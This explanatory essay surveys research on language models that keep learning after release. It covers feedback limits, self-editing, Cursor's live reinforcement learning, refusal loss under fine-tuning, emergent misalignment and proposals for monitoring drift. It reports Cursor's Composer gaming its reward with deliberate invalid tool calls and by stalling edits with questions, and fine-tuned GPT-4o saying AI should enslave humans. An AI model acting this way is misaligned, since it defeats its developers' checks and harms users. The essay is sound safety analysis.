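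If the copy's 100,000 daily tokens make up 20 tasks, each with a clear pass or fail, the results give it at most 20 bits a day, or 7,300 a year. Next-word training on the same tokens could supply up to about 110 million bits a year. Thinking Machines used about 320,000 scored attempts in one of its mathematics experiments, and reports that DeepSeek used 5.3 million to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. At 20 attempts a day, the copy would need 44 years to collect as many as the mathematics experiment used, and more than 700 years to collect as many as R1-Zero used.

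Real users make the supply thinner still. They don't comment on every task, and some of their comments are wrong. A verdict that is wrong with probability e carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

when the copy passes half its tasks. With one wrong verdict in five, that is 0.28 bits. If the user gives a verdict on only 4 of the 20 tasks, the copy gets about 400 bits a year.

These figures are upper limits on information of any kind, useful or not. Ord warns that the argument may be weaker than it seems, since much of what pretraining absorbs is worthless and a check could award partial credit. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge points out that reinforcement learning sometimes produces large gains in as few as ten steps, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is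 that each bit of reward concerns exactly what the developer wants, while most of the bits in ordinary text concern something else.

Millidge accepts that the shortage of bits is real. He thinks reinforcement learning works only when a strong model needs a small change, and that it could never teach a model a language from scratch. Ord similarly suspects that reinforcement learning makes a model much better at the tasks a developer trains it on but little better at others. He cites a DeepMind system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. If they are right, the scarcity of rewards limits how many different things a single copy can learn more than how good it can become at one of them.

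### Learning from one user's reactions

Kongsilp (2026) ran the closest test of the third premise in *Learning through Discernment*. He gave small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, 30 tasks a day from one simulated user. Each night he trained an adapter on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. He repeated this in 127 runs, each lasting from two weeks to a year of simulated time. Most of the tasks were purchases in an artificial online shop.

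The results depended on how attempts were judged. When the model judged its own work, it improved for a while and then got worse. Kongsilp also trained a separate model to judge attempts from the user's reactions. One version counted polite thanks as approval, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five runs that used it stayed close to the performance of runs trained on the true outcomes. They then declined, and by day 60 they were no better than the models that judged themselves.

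The lessons in those last runs were still accurate, but there were few of them. This supports the premise, although the experiment's design may explain part of the decline. Each night's training used only the 150 most recent examples, so older lessons dropped out. A larger replay store might have preserved them.

Kongsilp also tested customer service, where the customer can't see whether the agent has changed a booking or issued a refund. The separate model read the customers' reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Reading reactions better can't fix this, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. The models were tiny and the users simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models with real users, but real people do thank assistants for failed work.

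A user's reply can also tell the model much more than pass or fail. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a form of the self-distillation described earlier. The model calculates the probability of each token in its own answer twice, the second time with the user's reply in view, and each token gets the score

log(probability with the reply in view / probability without it)

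For example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds a sentence of explanation, and the user complains. When the model is shown the complaint, it assigns the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of one of them falls from 50% to 5%, that word's score is −2.3, and training makes it rarer in future. The model learns which part of its answer was wrong, which it could not learn from a single score for the whole answer.

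The researchers trained four open models on 14,000 real conversations (about 50,000 exchanges). The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge. Graders preferred a smaller model's answers 46.1% of the time after training, up from 37.9%, but that model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming questions. The conversations came from many people, and a single copy that had 20 exchanges a day would take about seven years to collect that many exchanges.

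Even a clear reply from a user doesn't show how widely it applies. A user who asks for a shorter email may want all emails shorter, or only that one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply can imply several changes for different situations, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change.

### Turning a little text into a lot

A copy with few documents can still train on a large amount of text if a language model rewrites them. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method that lists the people, places and ideas in a document and has a language model write about how they relate. A document with 100 such items has 4,950 pairs, so a short text can yield many different passages about the same facts.

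The researchers started with 1.3 million tokens of articles and books, about what the imaginary copy handles in 13 days. They used GPT-4 to turn these into 455 million tokens of new text, 350 times as much. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the new text and asked it questions about the original articles and books without letting it see them. Its accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of synthetic text doubled, up to the full 455 million tokens.

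*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which develops the same work, reports that the trained model improved 80% as much as it would have with access to the documents. Repeatedly rephrasing the documents worked much less well, so the variety of the new text matters as well as its length.

The method makes facts easier to learn but cannot add facts missing from both the documents and the model that writes the training material. GPT-4 was much more capable than the model being trained, and some of the benefit may have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. A deployed copy learning without another model would have to write its own training material.

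Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn to do this well. Their system, SEAL, works through a repeated loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes on what follows from it.
2. For each set, the researchers train a copy of the model on the notes, using an adapter.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
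4. The researchers train the original model to write more notes like the ones that produced the best copy.

They used Qwen2.5-7B and short passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage, after learning either one passage at a time or 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
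| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage barely raised the model's score, as the third premise would predict. But once the model had learned to write good notes on the passage, training on those notes raised the score by 14 points. The scarcity therefore came partly from how the model was trained on the passage. A model of this size also learned to write notes as useful as those of a much larger one.

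In a second test, a 1-billion-weight Llama model chose how to vary a few examples of a visual puzzle and which training settings to use. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before SEAL and 72.5% after. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because a model of this kind could solve them with the right training.

When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL one new passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, although it never collapsed. They did nothing to prevent forgetting, so replay might have helped. Computation and supervision are also obstacles. Testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, and the loop needs questions with known answers, which a user's documents don't come with. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

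The model also has limited control over its own training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-editing model could in principle run any code to change itself, but that in SEAL and in the paper's follow-up to it, the model only supplies training data and settings for a fixed procedure.

### Reinforcement learning from one example

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence against the third premise. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. The average score across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

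One of the problems that worked well is to find the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail. The last step is taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. Before training, the model already gave 12.7 in more than half of its attempts. The answer key lists 12.8, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer. The model soon gave 12.8 almost every time, yet its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand further steps.

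The model trained on only one example, but it tried the problem 1,024 times at each step. Its best result with the sail problem came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. A user could never supply that much experience, but a copy with spare computing time could generate its own by practising overnight on a single problem whose answer it could check. The experiment replaces data with computation, so a limit based only on the number of tokens a copy encounters in its work can't apply to every kind of learning.

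The researchers also picked the training step where the model scored best on the tests, so the gains look somewhat larger than an operator could count on.

### Acquiring an ability or bringing it out

A defender of the third premise could reply that the problem about the sail taught the model no mathematics, and that training only led the model to use an ability it already had. Wang and colleagues lean towards this view, and their further experiments support it.

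When they removed the reward and trained the model only to give more varied answers, its MATH500 score still rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. It reached 64.4% when the answer key was 929,725, an absurd value the model could never match, and 57.0% when the key was 4, a wrong but believable answer. Since the gains appeared without the correct cube root, it is unlikely to have caused them.

Much of the improvement came from fixing the form of the model's answers. Before training, the model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never stated a result, which the marker counted as wrong. The researchers found that the same fix accounted for much of the benefit of training on the larger set of problems, though training on some single examples produced gains beyond this fix.

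The choice of model also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem, its score rose only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on 1,209 problems raised it even less, to 43.2%, so the Llama result doesn't prove that one example is useless for other models. Thinking Machines avoided the Qwen models in its main reinforcement learning experiments because their pretraining had included data that improved their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what later training adds.

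Later work extends the finding without changing this interpretation. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully designed problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics, and outperformed training on larger datasets. The paper describes the training as eliciting reasoning. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

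Giving the model many attempts at a problem before training can help distinguish the two cases. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises its first-attempt success rate to 80% has mostly made an existing ability reliable. If the model fails thousands of attempts before training and succeeds afterwards, it has probably acquired a new ability.

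Small datasets can do that too when the new material consists of facts. The disaster articles that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used for self-distillation amounted to only two days of the imaginary copy's tokens. There is no comparable result for a broad new skill. The evidence suggests that a lone copy can learn the facts in its user's documents and become much better at things it could already partly do, but would struggle to learn a skill that its pretraining left out.

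For someone relying on an old test, an ability that training brought out can matter as much as one it created. The Qwen model's score of 36% would have badly underestimated the same model after it had practised one problem. If the ability already existed, the copy may have learned little, but the test at release missed much of what the model could do. Briefly retraining the model before the test, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, would reduce how much the test misses.

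### Pooling the experience of many copies

Pooling updates across copies removes most of the data scarcity. If a million copies each complete 20 scored tasks a day, together they produce 5.3 million results, the number used for R1-Zero, in less than seven hours.

Pooling data from many copies also makes noisy feedback usable. Suppose users keep half of a model's suggestions, and an update raises the share to 52%. The developer needs about 5,000 suggestions from each version before the difference is twice its standard error. A million copies, each making 20 suggestions a day, would collect that data in under a minute. A single copy would take 250 days to test each version, and its user's work might have changed by then.

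Some problems remain at any scale. Random mistakes average out, but if users often thank an assistant that has failed them, a million users will teach the model the same wrong lesson. A million copies also see much of the same material, so they don't provide a million times as much new knowledge as one copy. Their users want different things, and a shared model learns mainly what suits most of them. Finally, the data has to leave the user's device, which is one reason Kongsilp studied copies that learn alone.

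### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described training two of its models this way. The first, Tab, suggests the next edit as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reported that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company gave users a version of the model, recorded which suggestions they accepted, updated the weights and released the updated model. Each cycle took an hour and a half to two hours.

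In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. After training, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them.

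These two figures nearly cancel, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 in the same situations and users would accept about 30 of those. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49. That is a real benefit to programmers, but it is clearer evidence that the model learned when not to make a suggestion than that it got better at writing code.

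The second model, Composer, carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described its training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it only if it finds no significant decline. The whole cycle takes about five hours. A single copy collecting 100,000 tokens a day would need about 27 years to reach one billion.

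To measure the gains, Cursor gave some users the older version of Composer 1.5 and others the newer one. Programmers kept 2.28% more of the new version's edits in their code and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These improvements are modest, and the company has a commercial interest in reporting them. Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is so noisy that they need large batches to make any progress.

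Composer also found a way to avoid bad scores without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any attempt in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

In another case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because the reward included no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, who will complain if their work isn't done. But the staff found the drop in editing by monitoring the model's behaviour, which no one would be doing for a lone copy.

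Cursor's experience shows that a company can update a model's weights from live use several times a day and still improve its product. One new version every five hours is about 1,750 a year. This is not continual learning in the strict sense, because the developer issues each version, but old test results go out of date in much the same way.

Composer is weaker evidence that live feedback can raise a model's general capability, because most of its skill came from other training. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that the later Composer 2.5 starts from the open model behind Kimi K2.5, and that the company credits its gains to larger-scale training, better practice environments and new learning methods. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 took 6.7 minutes per task on a set of coding tests, compared with 8.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a medium setting. Those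 tests cover only programming and don't separate the contribution of live feedback from everything else.

Programming inside one editor also suits this method unusually well. Users accept or reject an edit within an hour, millions of them do similar work, and the editor records whether the code survives. Someone who asks a general assistant for legal advice may not find out for months whether it was right, and may never tell the assistant. Cursor also expects its users to respond less often as its agents take on longer tasks, though each response will then cover a complete piece of work. For general models, the nearest evidence comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues, who measured a small improvement after a single round of training on ordinary conversations.

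## Changes that a ceiling on general capability does not prevent

A model can do more harm without becoming more generally capable. It might refuse less often, improve at one dangerous skill while its other skills decline, or be given better notes and tools. The argument's fourth premise, that general capability is what makes a model dangerous, leaves out these changes. A proof that general capability had stopped growing would therefore not show that the danger had stopped growing too.

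For harm that begins with a dangerous request, a rough formula separates the parts:

harmful results = dangerous requests × chance that the model helps × chance that its help works

A ceiling on capability limits only the last factor, and only if the ceiling covers the skill in question. Refusal training acts on the middle factor, and forgetting can undo that training.

### Losing the habit of refusing

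*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data weakened the refusals of Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. After training on one ordinary instruction dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst harm rating to 31.8% of the prohibited requests in the test. The fine-tuned models were still good at ordinary tasks, so a check of general capability would have missed the change. The researchers suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or training for helpfulness might conflict with it.

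Those models are now old, and each went through a single round of training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two open models on three tasks, one after another, in all six possible orders. The tasks were programming, summarising German text and answering science questions. After each stage, an automatic judge counted how many of 240 harmful requests the model answered harmfully.

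The share was higher at the end than at the start in every order. On average it rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B. Gemma-2-9B changed less, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Llama's and Mistral's scores on the two earlier tasks fell by no more than 2.3 points on average from their peak, so an operator who checked only task performance would have seen almost no forgetting.

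Llama's rate of harmful answers rose almost sixfold. Even if its help had become a fifth less likely to work, the formula above would give 4.6 times as many harmful results from the same requests. This is only an illustration, because the judge assessed whether an answer was harmful but not whether anyone could have used it.

The damage also depended on the earlier updates. Science questions raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points when they were the first task, but by about 17 points on average when they were the last. Later updates sometimes partly repaired the damage. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final stage, programming. Testing an update on the released model would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of the same update months later.

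### Protecting refusals during later training

If a model can forget to refuse harmful requests as it forgets other things, methods that reduce forgetting should help it keep refusing. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested several such methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model that they had first trained to refuse harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, 66.0% of harmful requests succeeded. With a method called dark experience replay, 0.5% succeeded, and the model scored 22.0% in mathematics, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

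The method stores a few safety examples together with the raw scores that the model gave to each possible next token before the new training. It then adds a penalty for changing those scores:

loss = loss on new data + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

There were only 5% as many stored examples as new ones. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, did much worse, with harmful requests still succeeding 44.8% of the time. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that research on continual learning has focused more on preserving skill at tasks than on preserving alignment. The results from Alssum and colleagues suggest that some of the same methods preserve both.

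Dark experience replay also worked when a tenth of the new mathematics data was harmful. Harmful requests succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% under ordinary fine-tuning. But the protected model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while the unprotected one refused 1.3%. Another method, which keeps the model's internal representations of the new data close to their old values, caused fewer needless refusals but failed when a fifth of the data was harmful.

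Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated two kinds of protection that researchers often combine. One trains the model on stored examples of good behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The other keeps the model's outputs on those same requests close to the released model's. The table gives averages over three of the six task orders. "Needless refusals" are refusals of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

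| Version | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, needless refusals | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| After three tasks, no protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Training on good examples | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Staying close to the released model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

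Keeping the models close to their released versions preserved most of their behavior, good and bad. Llama kept its low rate of harmful answers, but Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Training on good examples almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also made Mistral refuse most of the harmless requests that sounded risky, which is a large drift too, although in a safer direction. Neither method noticeably reduced what the models learned from the three tasks.

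These results are evidence against the claim that continual learning must weaken a model's refusals. A developer can probably prevent most of the loss with modest effort, although the results cover only three updates and nobody has shown that the protection lasts through hundreds. An earlier attempt by Qi and colleagues worked less well. When they mixed 500 safety examples into the instruction data, the share of answers given the worst rating fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, and doubling the number of examples brought no further improvement.

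Replaying a broad mix of old data to preserve a model's refusals also weakens the case for limited drift, because it preserves the old skills that forgetting was supposed to erase. A developer could hope to keep the refusals while other skills decayed only by replaying safety examples alone.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model can become dangerous in ways that a test of refusals doesn't measure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to programming by saying that AI should enslave humans, or by giving dangerous advice to people with everyday problems. GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time, up from 0% before the training, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. The researchers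 chose the questions to reveal this behavior, which they call emergent misalignment, so the percentages don't predict how often it would appear in ordinary use.

These models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models that the researchers had trained to comply with such requests rarely refused them but showed no comparable change elsewhere. A tester who looked only for lost refusals could therefore pass a model with emergent misalignment. The rough formula also misses this kind of harm, because the user hasn't asked for anything dangerous.

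Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent the training data implies probably matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think narrow training strengthens a malicious persona already latent in the model, some attribute the effect to the intent or context that the data implies, and others attribute it to the training process itself.

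Later studies extended the finding to other material, including bad medical advice and recommendations for extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Betley and colleagues also cite a study in which learning to exploit loopholes in a reward had similar effects. Cursor's Composer model learned to exploit such loopholes from live use, as described in the previous section, but Cursor has not reported any wider change in the model's behaviour.

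*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Larger models were more susceptible. Betley and colleagues likewise saw almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models. These results weaken the hope that scale will make updates safer, because larger models usually lose a smaller share of their old knowledge but seem more prone to emergent misalignment.

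Stopping training early helped in most cases. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models learned the task before they became misaligned, and stopping in time kept more than 90% of their performance on it. Betley and colleagues are less hopeful, because their models kept improving at the narrow task as misalignment grew. The two findings are compatible, since most of the misalignment may develop while the models gain the last few percentage points of skill. Early stopping is harder to apply to a model that learns from its daily work, since that training has no planned end.

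*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three other remedies that developers use in production. All three reduced misaligned behaviour but did not eliminate it. The remaining misaligned behaviour appeared only in particular contexts, including entirely harmless ones, so a test that didn't include those contexts would miss it.

Nearly all these experiments used deliberately bad training data, much of it written by other models. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to look for the effect in data from ordinary sources. It is unknown whether honest office work could cause anything similar. But milder side effects do occur in normal development. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after training rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality.

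### One dangerous skill can grow while the average falls

Suppose testers test a model in five fields and decide that a score of 55 in breaking into computers would be dangerous. The model then learns for six months from a security company's work. The scores below are invented.

| Field | At release | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 66 |
| General knowledge | 72 | 63 |
| Writing | 75 | 70 |
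| Foreign languages | 68 | 58 |
| Breaking into computers | 40 | 58 |
| Average | 65 | 63 |

The model has forgotten something in four fields, and its average has fallen by two points. By the argument's measure it has become less capable, even though it has passed the danger threshold. If the average covered 50 fields, an 18-point rise in one would add only 0.36 points, which small losses elsewhere could easily offset.

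Real training produces the same pattern in harmless subjects. The models that Harmon and colleagues compared got better at mathematics but lost general knowledge. None of the experiments described here tracked a dangerous skill through months of real use, so how fast such a skill could grow is uncertain.

Dangerous skills depend on general ones, as a defender of the fourth premise could point out. Someone breaking into a computer network has to read documentation, plan and recover from mistakes, and a model that had lost these abilities could do little with its specialist knowledge. But a moderate general decline wouldn't prevent a dangerous skill from growing. Suppose an attack works only if the model gets both the technical part and the planning right. If its success rate rises from 40% to 70% on the technical part and falls from 90% to 80% on planning, its chance of getting both right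 rises from 36% to 56%. Only a steep general decline would prevent that growth, and users would probably stop using a model that had declined so much.

Training a model in one field can also improve its abilities in another. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a finding that including code in pretraining improves reasoning in ordinary language. An operator who monitors only the field in which a model works could miss improvements in other fields.

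### Ability stored outside the weights

The argument's first two premises concern training, and a system can improve without any, through its context window or an external store.

An agent that maintains a company's software might do jobs with ten steps, each of which depends on some local detail, such as where a setting is kept. If it guesses correctly 80% of the time, it completes 11% of jobs (0.8¹⁰). Keeping notes and reading them before each step could raise its success rate to 98% per step, and it would then complete 82% of jobs with no change to its weights.

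Saving notes to a file involves neither catastrophic forgetting nor loss of plasticity, because a new note doesn't damage old ones and the hundredth is as easy to save as the first. Scarce data matters less too, because one sentence in a file can be enough to prevent a mistake, while training may need many reworded versions of the same fact, as in the EntiGraph experiments. If many agents share one store of notes, each can use what the others have learned without a pooled training update.

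A system that relies on an external store has to find the right note among thousands, and Pacchiardi and colleagues report that models become less accurate as their context grows very long. Old notes can also influence which notes the system retrieves next, so an early mistake may reinforce itself. Patel's doubt that written notes can convey practical skill is reasonable for some kinds of work, but less so for software, because an agent can save a working program and run it again without relearning anything.

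Giving a system tools changes what it can do even more abruptly. A model that knows how to move money can't do so until someone connects it to a bank account. Pacchiardi and colleagues' behavioural profile leaves out such permissions, so a system could become far more dangerous while its profile stayed the same. A release test covers this risk only if the testers give the model tools similar to those it will have in use.

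Refusals can also weaken without training. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that current models' safeguards sometimes erode during a long conversation. This erosion ends with the session unless the system writes its conclusions into its permanent notes. If the notes are in ordinary language, operators can at least read them and delete the harmful ones.

### What a safety margin can rely on

Testers who know that a model may change can leave a safety margin between the score they measure and the score they consider dangerous. In the invented example, the model scored 40 at release and the threshold was 55, so the margin was 15 points. Whether that is enough depends on what the testers know about how the model changes.

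The best basis for relying on the test at release would be a proof that the score could never exceed a ceiling, such as 50. The test would then remain valid for that skill indefinitely. The proof would have to cover the dangerous skill itself, with whatever notes and tools the system might acquire. The system's willingness to help would need a separate proof. No such proof exists. Neither the estimates of how much a weight can store nor the entropy formula for reinforcement learning shows how good a model can become at breaking into computers.

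A measured rate of change supports a weaker but useful conclusion, the date of the next test:

time until retest = (threshold − score − testing error) ÷ fastest plausible rate

If the test may be wrong by 3 points and the score could rise by as much as 1.5 points a month, the testers should test again within 8 months. The argument is most useful for setting this interval. A slow rate is plausible for a lone instance that learns only from its user's work, at least for skills that its pretraining left out. The calculation fails if the developer starts pooling updates, or if the instance starts practising on its own with problems it can check.

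Past rates of change can also mislead. Training on science questions weakened Llama's refusals several times as much when the model had already been trained on other tasks. When Betley and colleagues trained a Qwen model on either secure or insecure code, the two versions scored about the same on measures of alignment for the first 40 or so training steps, then diverged. Someone who had measured the rate of change over only those first steps would have expected no problem.

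The weakest basis for believing in a ceiling is that nobody has seen capabilities grow. If testers monitor 100 copies and none develops a dangerous skill, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of copies do so under the same conditions, or roughly 3/n for n copies. With a million copies in use, 3% would be 30,000. The rule assumes that the testers picked the copies at random and that their test would detect the skill. The sample is unlikely to include attackers' copies.

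Much of the evidence for limited drift comes from studies in which researchers ran a model through a few tasks and saw little net gain. Those results are evidence about the tasks used, but they don't establish a ceiling.

### Testing how a system changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators test the path a system takes as it learns, in addition to its starting point. They would build a sandbox, a controlled environment where many copies of the system could learn over long periods:

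1. Evaluators give each copy a long series of tasks. They write some series themselves, let simulated users react to the system in others, and in others let the system choose what to do next.
2. The copies learn by whatever means they would use after release, including notes and changes to the weights.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning and test each copy's capabilities and propensities.
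4. The records become training data for a monitor, a program that forecasts how a copy's behaviour will change from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.

The sandbox would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often ordinary use produces them. The monitor would follow copies after release and warn operators early. Knowing the range of likely outcomes matters most for harmless users. The monitor's forecast matters more when an attacker is steering a copy, because it may reveal the attempt in time to stop it.

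There is a little evidence that such forecasts are possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow training. From these recordings they could predict how well aligned its answers would be after the training. This is one forecast about one kind of training, and it is far from predicting how a model would change over months of varied work.

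Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles. One is that learning systems may be chaotic, with tiny differences growing until prediction fails, as in the weather. Suppose a forecast error starts at 0.1 points and doubles every month. After seven months it is 12.8 points, nearly the whole margin in the invented example. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 3.3 months.

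The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, states towards which it tends to settle. If a tray has two hollows, watching a hundred marbles roll into the nearer one reveals nothing about the other. Similarly, a learning assistant might settle into careful habits with most users and into complete obedience with a few who reward it for obeying, and the sandbox might never produce the second outcome. One pair of diverging copies is enough to demonstrate chaos, and one unexpected result reveals another attractor, but no number of well-behaved copies rules out either. An attacker can also search for the rare inputs that lead to a bad state.

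Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to design systems whose behaviour is easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, which makes copies with different histories more alike. If each month's learning reduced the difference between two copies by a fifth, a 10-point gap would shrink to 0.7 points in a year. Developers could also limit how much experience a copy accumulates, or add circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when the forecasts become unreliable. Each measure would limit some of the adaptation that makes continual learning attractive. The measures would be voluntary, and the researchers expect some developers not to adopt them.

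They also reply to several objections:

- Every general-purpose learner may be chaotic or have hidden attractors. They accept that this is possible and say that only experiments can settle it.
- Existing filters on a model's outputs may be enough. They think filters will still catch plainly harmful text, but could miss new abilities or detect them too late.
- Evaluators already fine-tune models to see what they might become. Such tests, they answer, make no use of information about what a particular copy is actually learning.
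- Evaluators could run a full set of tests after every update, as researchers do with systems that learn a few fixed tasks. They consider this impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user.

The last reply is convincing when a million copies learn separately, but less so when their updates are pooled. Cursor can test every new version of Composer because all its users share one model. Those tests measure whether quality has declined. A full set of safety tests would take longer, but developers could run the fastest of them on each version. Forecasting is most useful when copies learn separately, but it is still a proposal, since Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments with such a sandbox.

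### Drift bounds and triggers for retesting

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests rules that wouldn't require forecasting. A drift bound would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and exceeding a set distance would automatically trigger a new test. Developers would log what the model learned so that others could investigate it later. Testers would state in their reports how long the results remained valid. Barez acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

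The hardest part is choosing how to measure distance. The KL divergence between old and new outputs is a better guide than how far the weights have moved, but its average can be small even when an important behavior has changed a lot. Suppose a model used to always refuse a certain kind of request, which makes up 1% of its traffic, and now refuses it only 0.7% of the time. The divergence on those requests is about 5. If nothing else has changed, the average over all requests is only 0.05, far less than the 0.69 in the earlier example of harmless reinforcement learning.

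A useful bound would therefore need separate limits on how much the model's responses to dangerous requests can change. The experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado suggests that such limits are practical, because keeping outputs close to the original on 500 stored requests preserved most of the refusals without reducing what the models learned. Each update must be compared with the tested version, because many small permitted changes can add up to a large one if the developer compares each update only with the one before. If the tested version was unsafe, as Mistral was, staying close to it does little to make the model safe.

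Barez hopes that researchers will learn to check inside a model whether the mechanisms behind refusal are still intact, which could be quicker than testing its behaviour and give earlier warning. Present methods aren't reliable enough. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a direction in the models' internal activity that researchers have linked to refusal. In Mistral, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.74 after unprotected training and 0.72 after training on good examples, where 1 means identical. A limit on this measure would have treated the two versions about the same, although the first answered 69.6% of harmful requests and the second only 1.0%.

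Barez also suggests keeping a model's safety mechanisms separate from the parts that learn. Freezing the original weights and training an adapter isn't enough, because the adapter still changes the output. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained only adapters, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that even a rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment. A separate filter that never learns from users would be better protected, though it could miss abilities its designers didn't anticipate.

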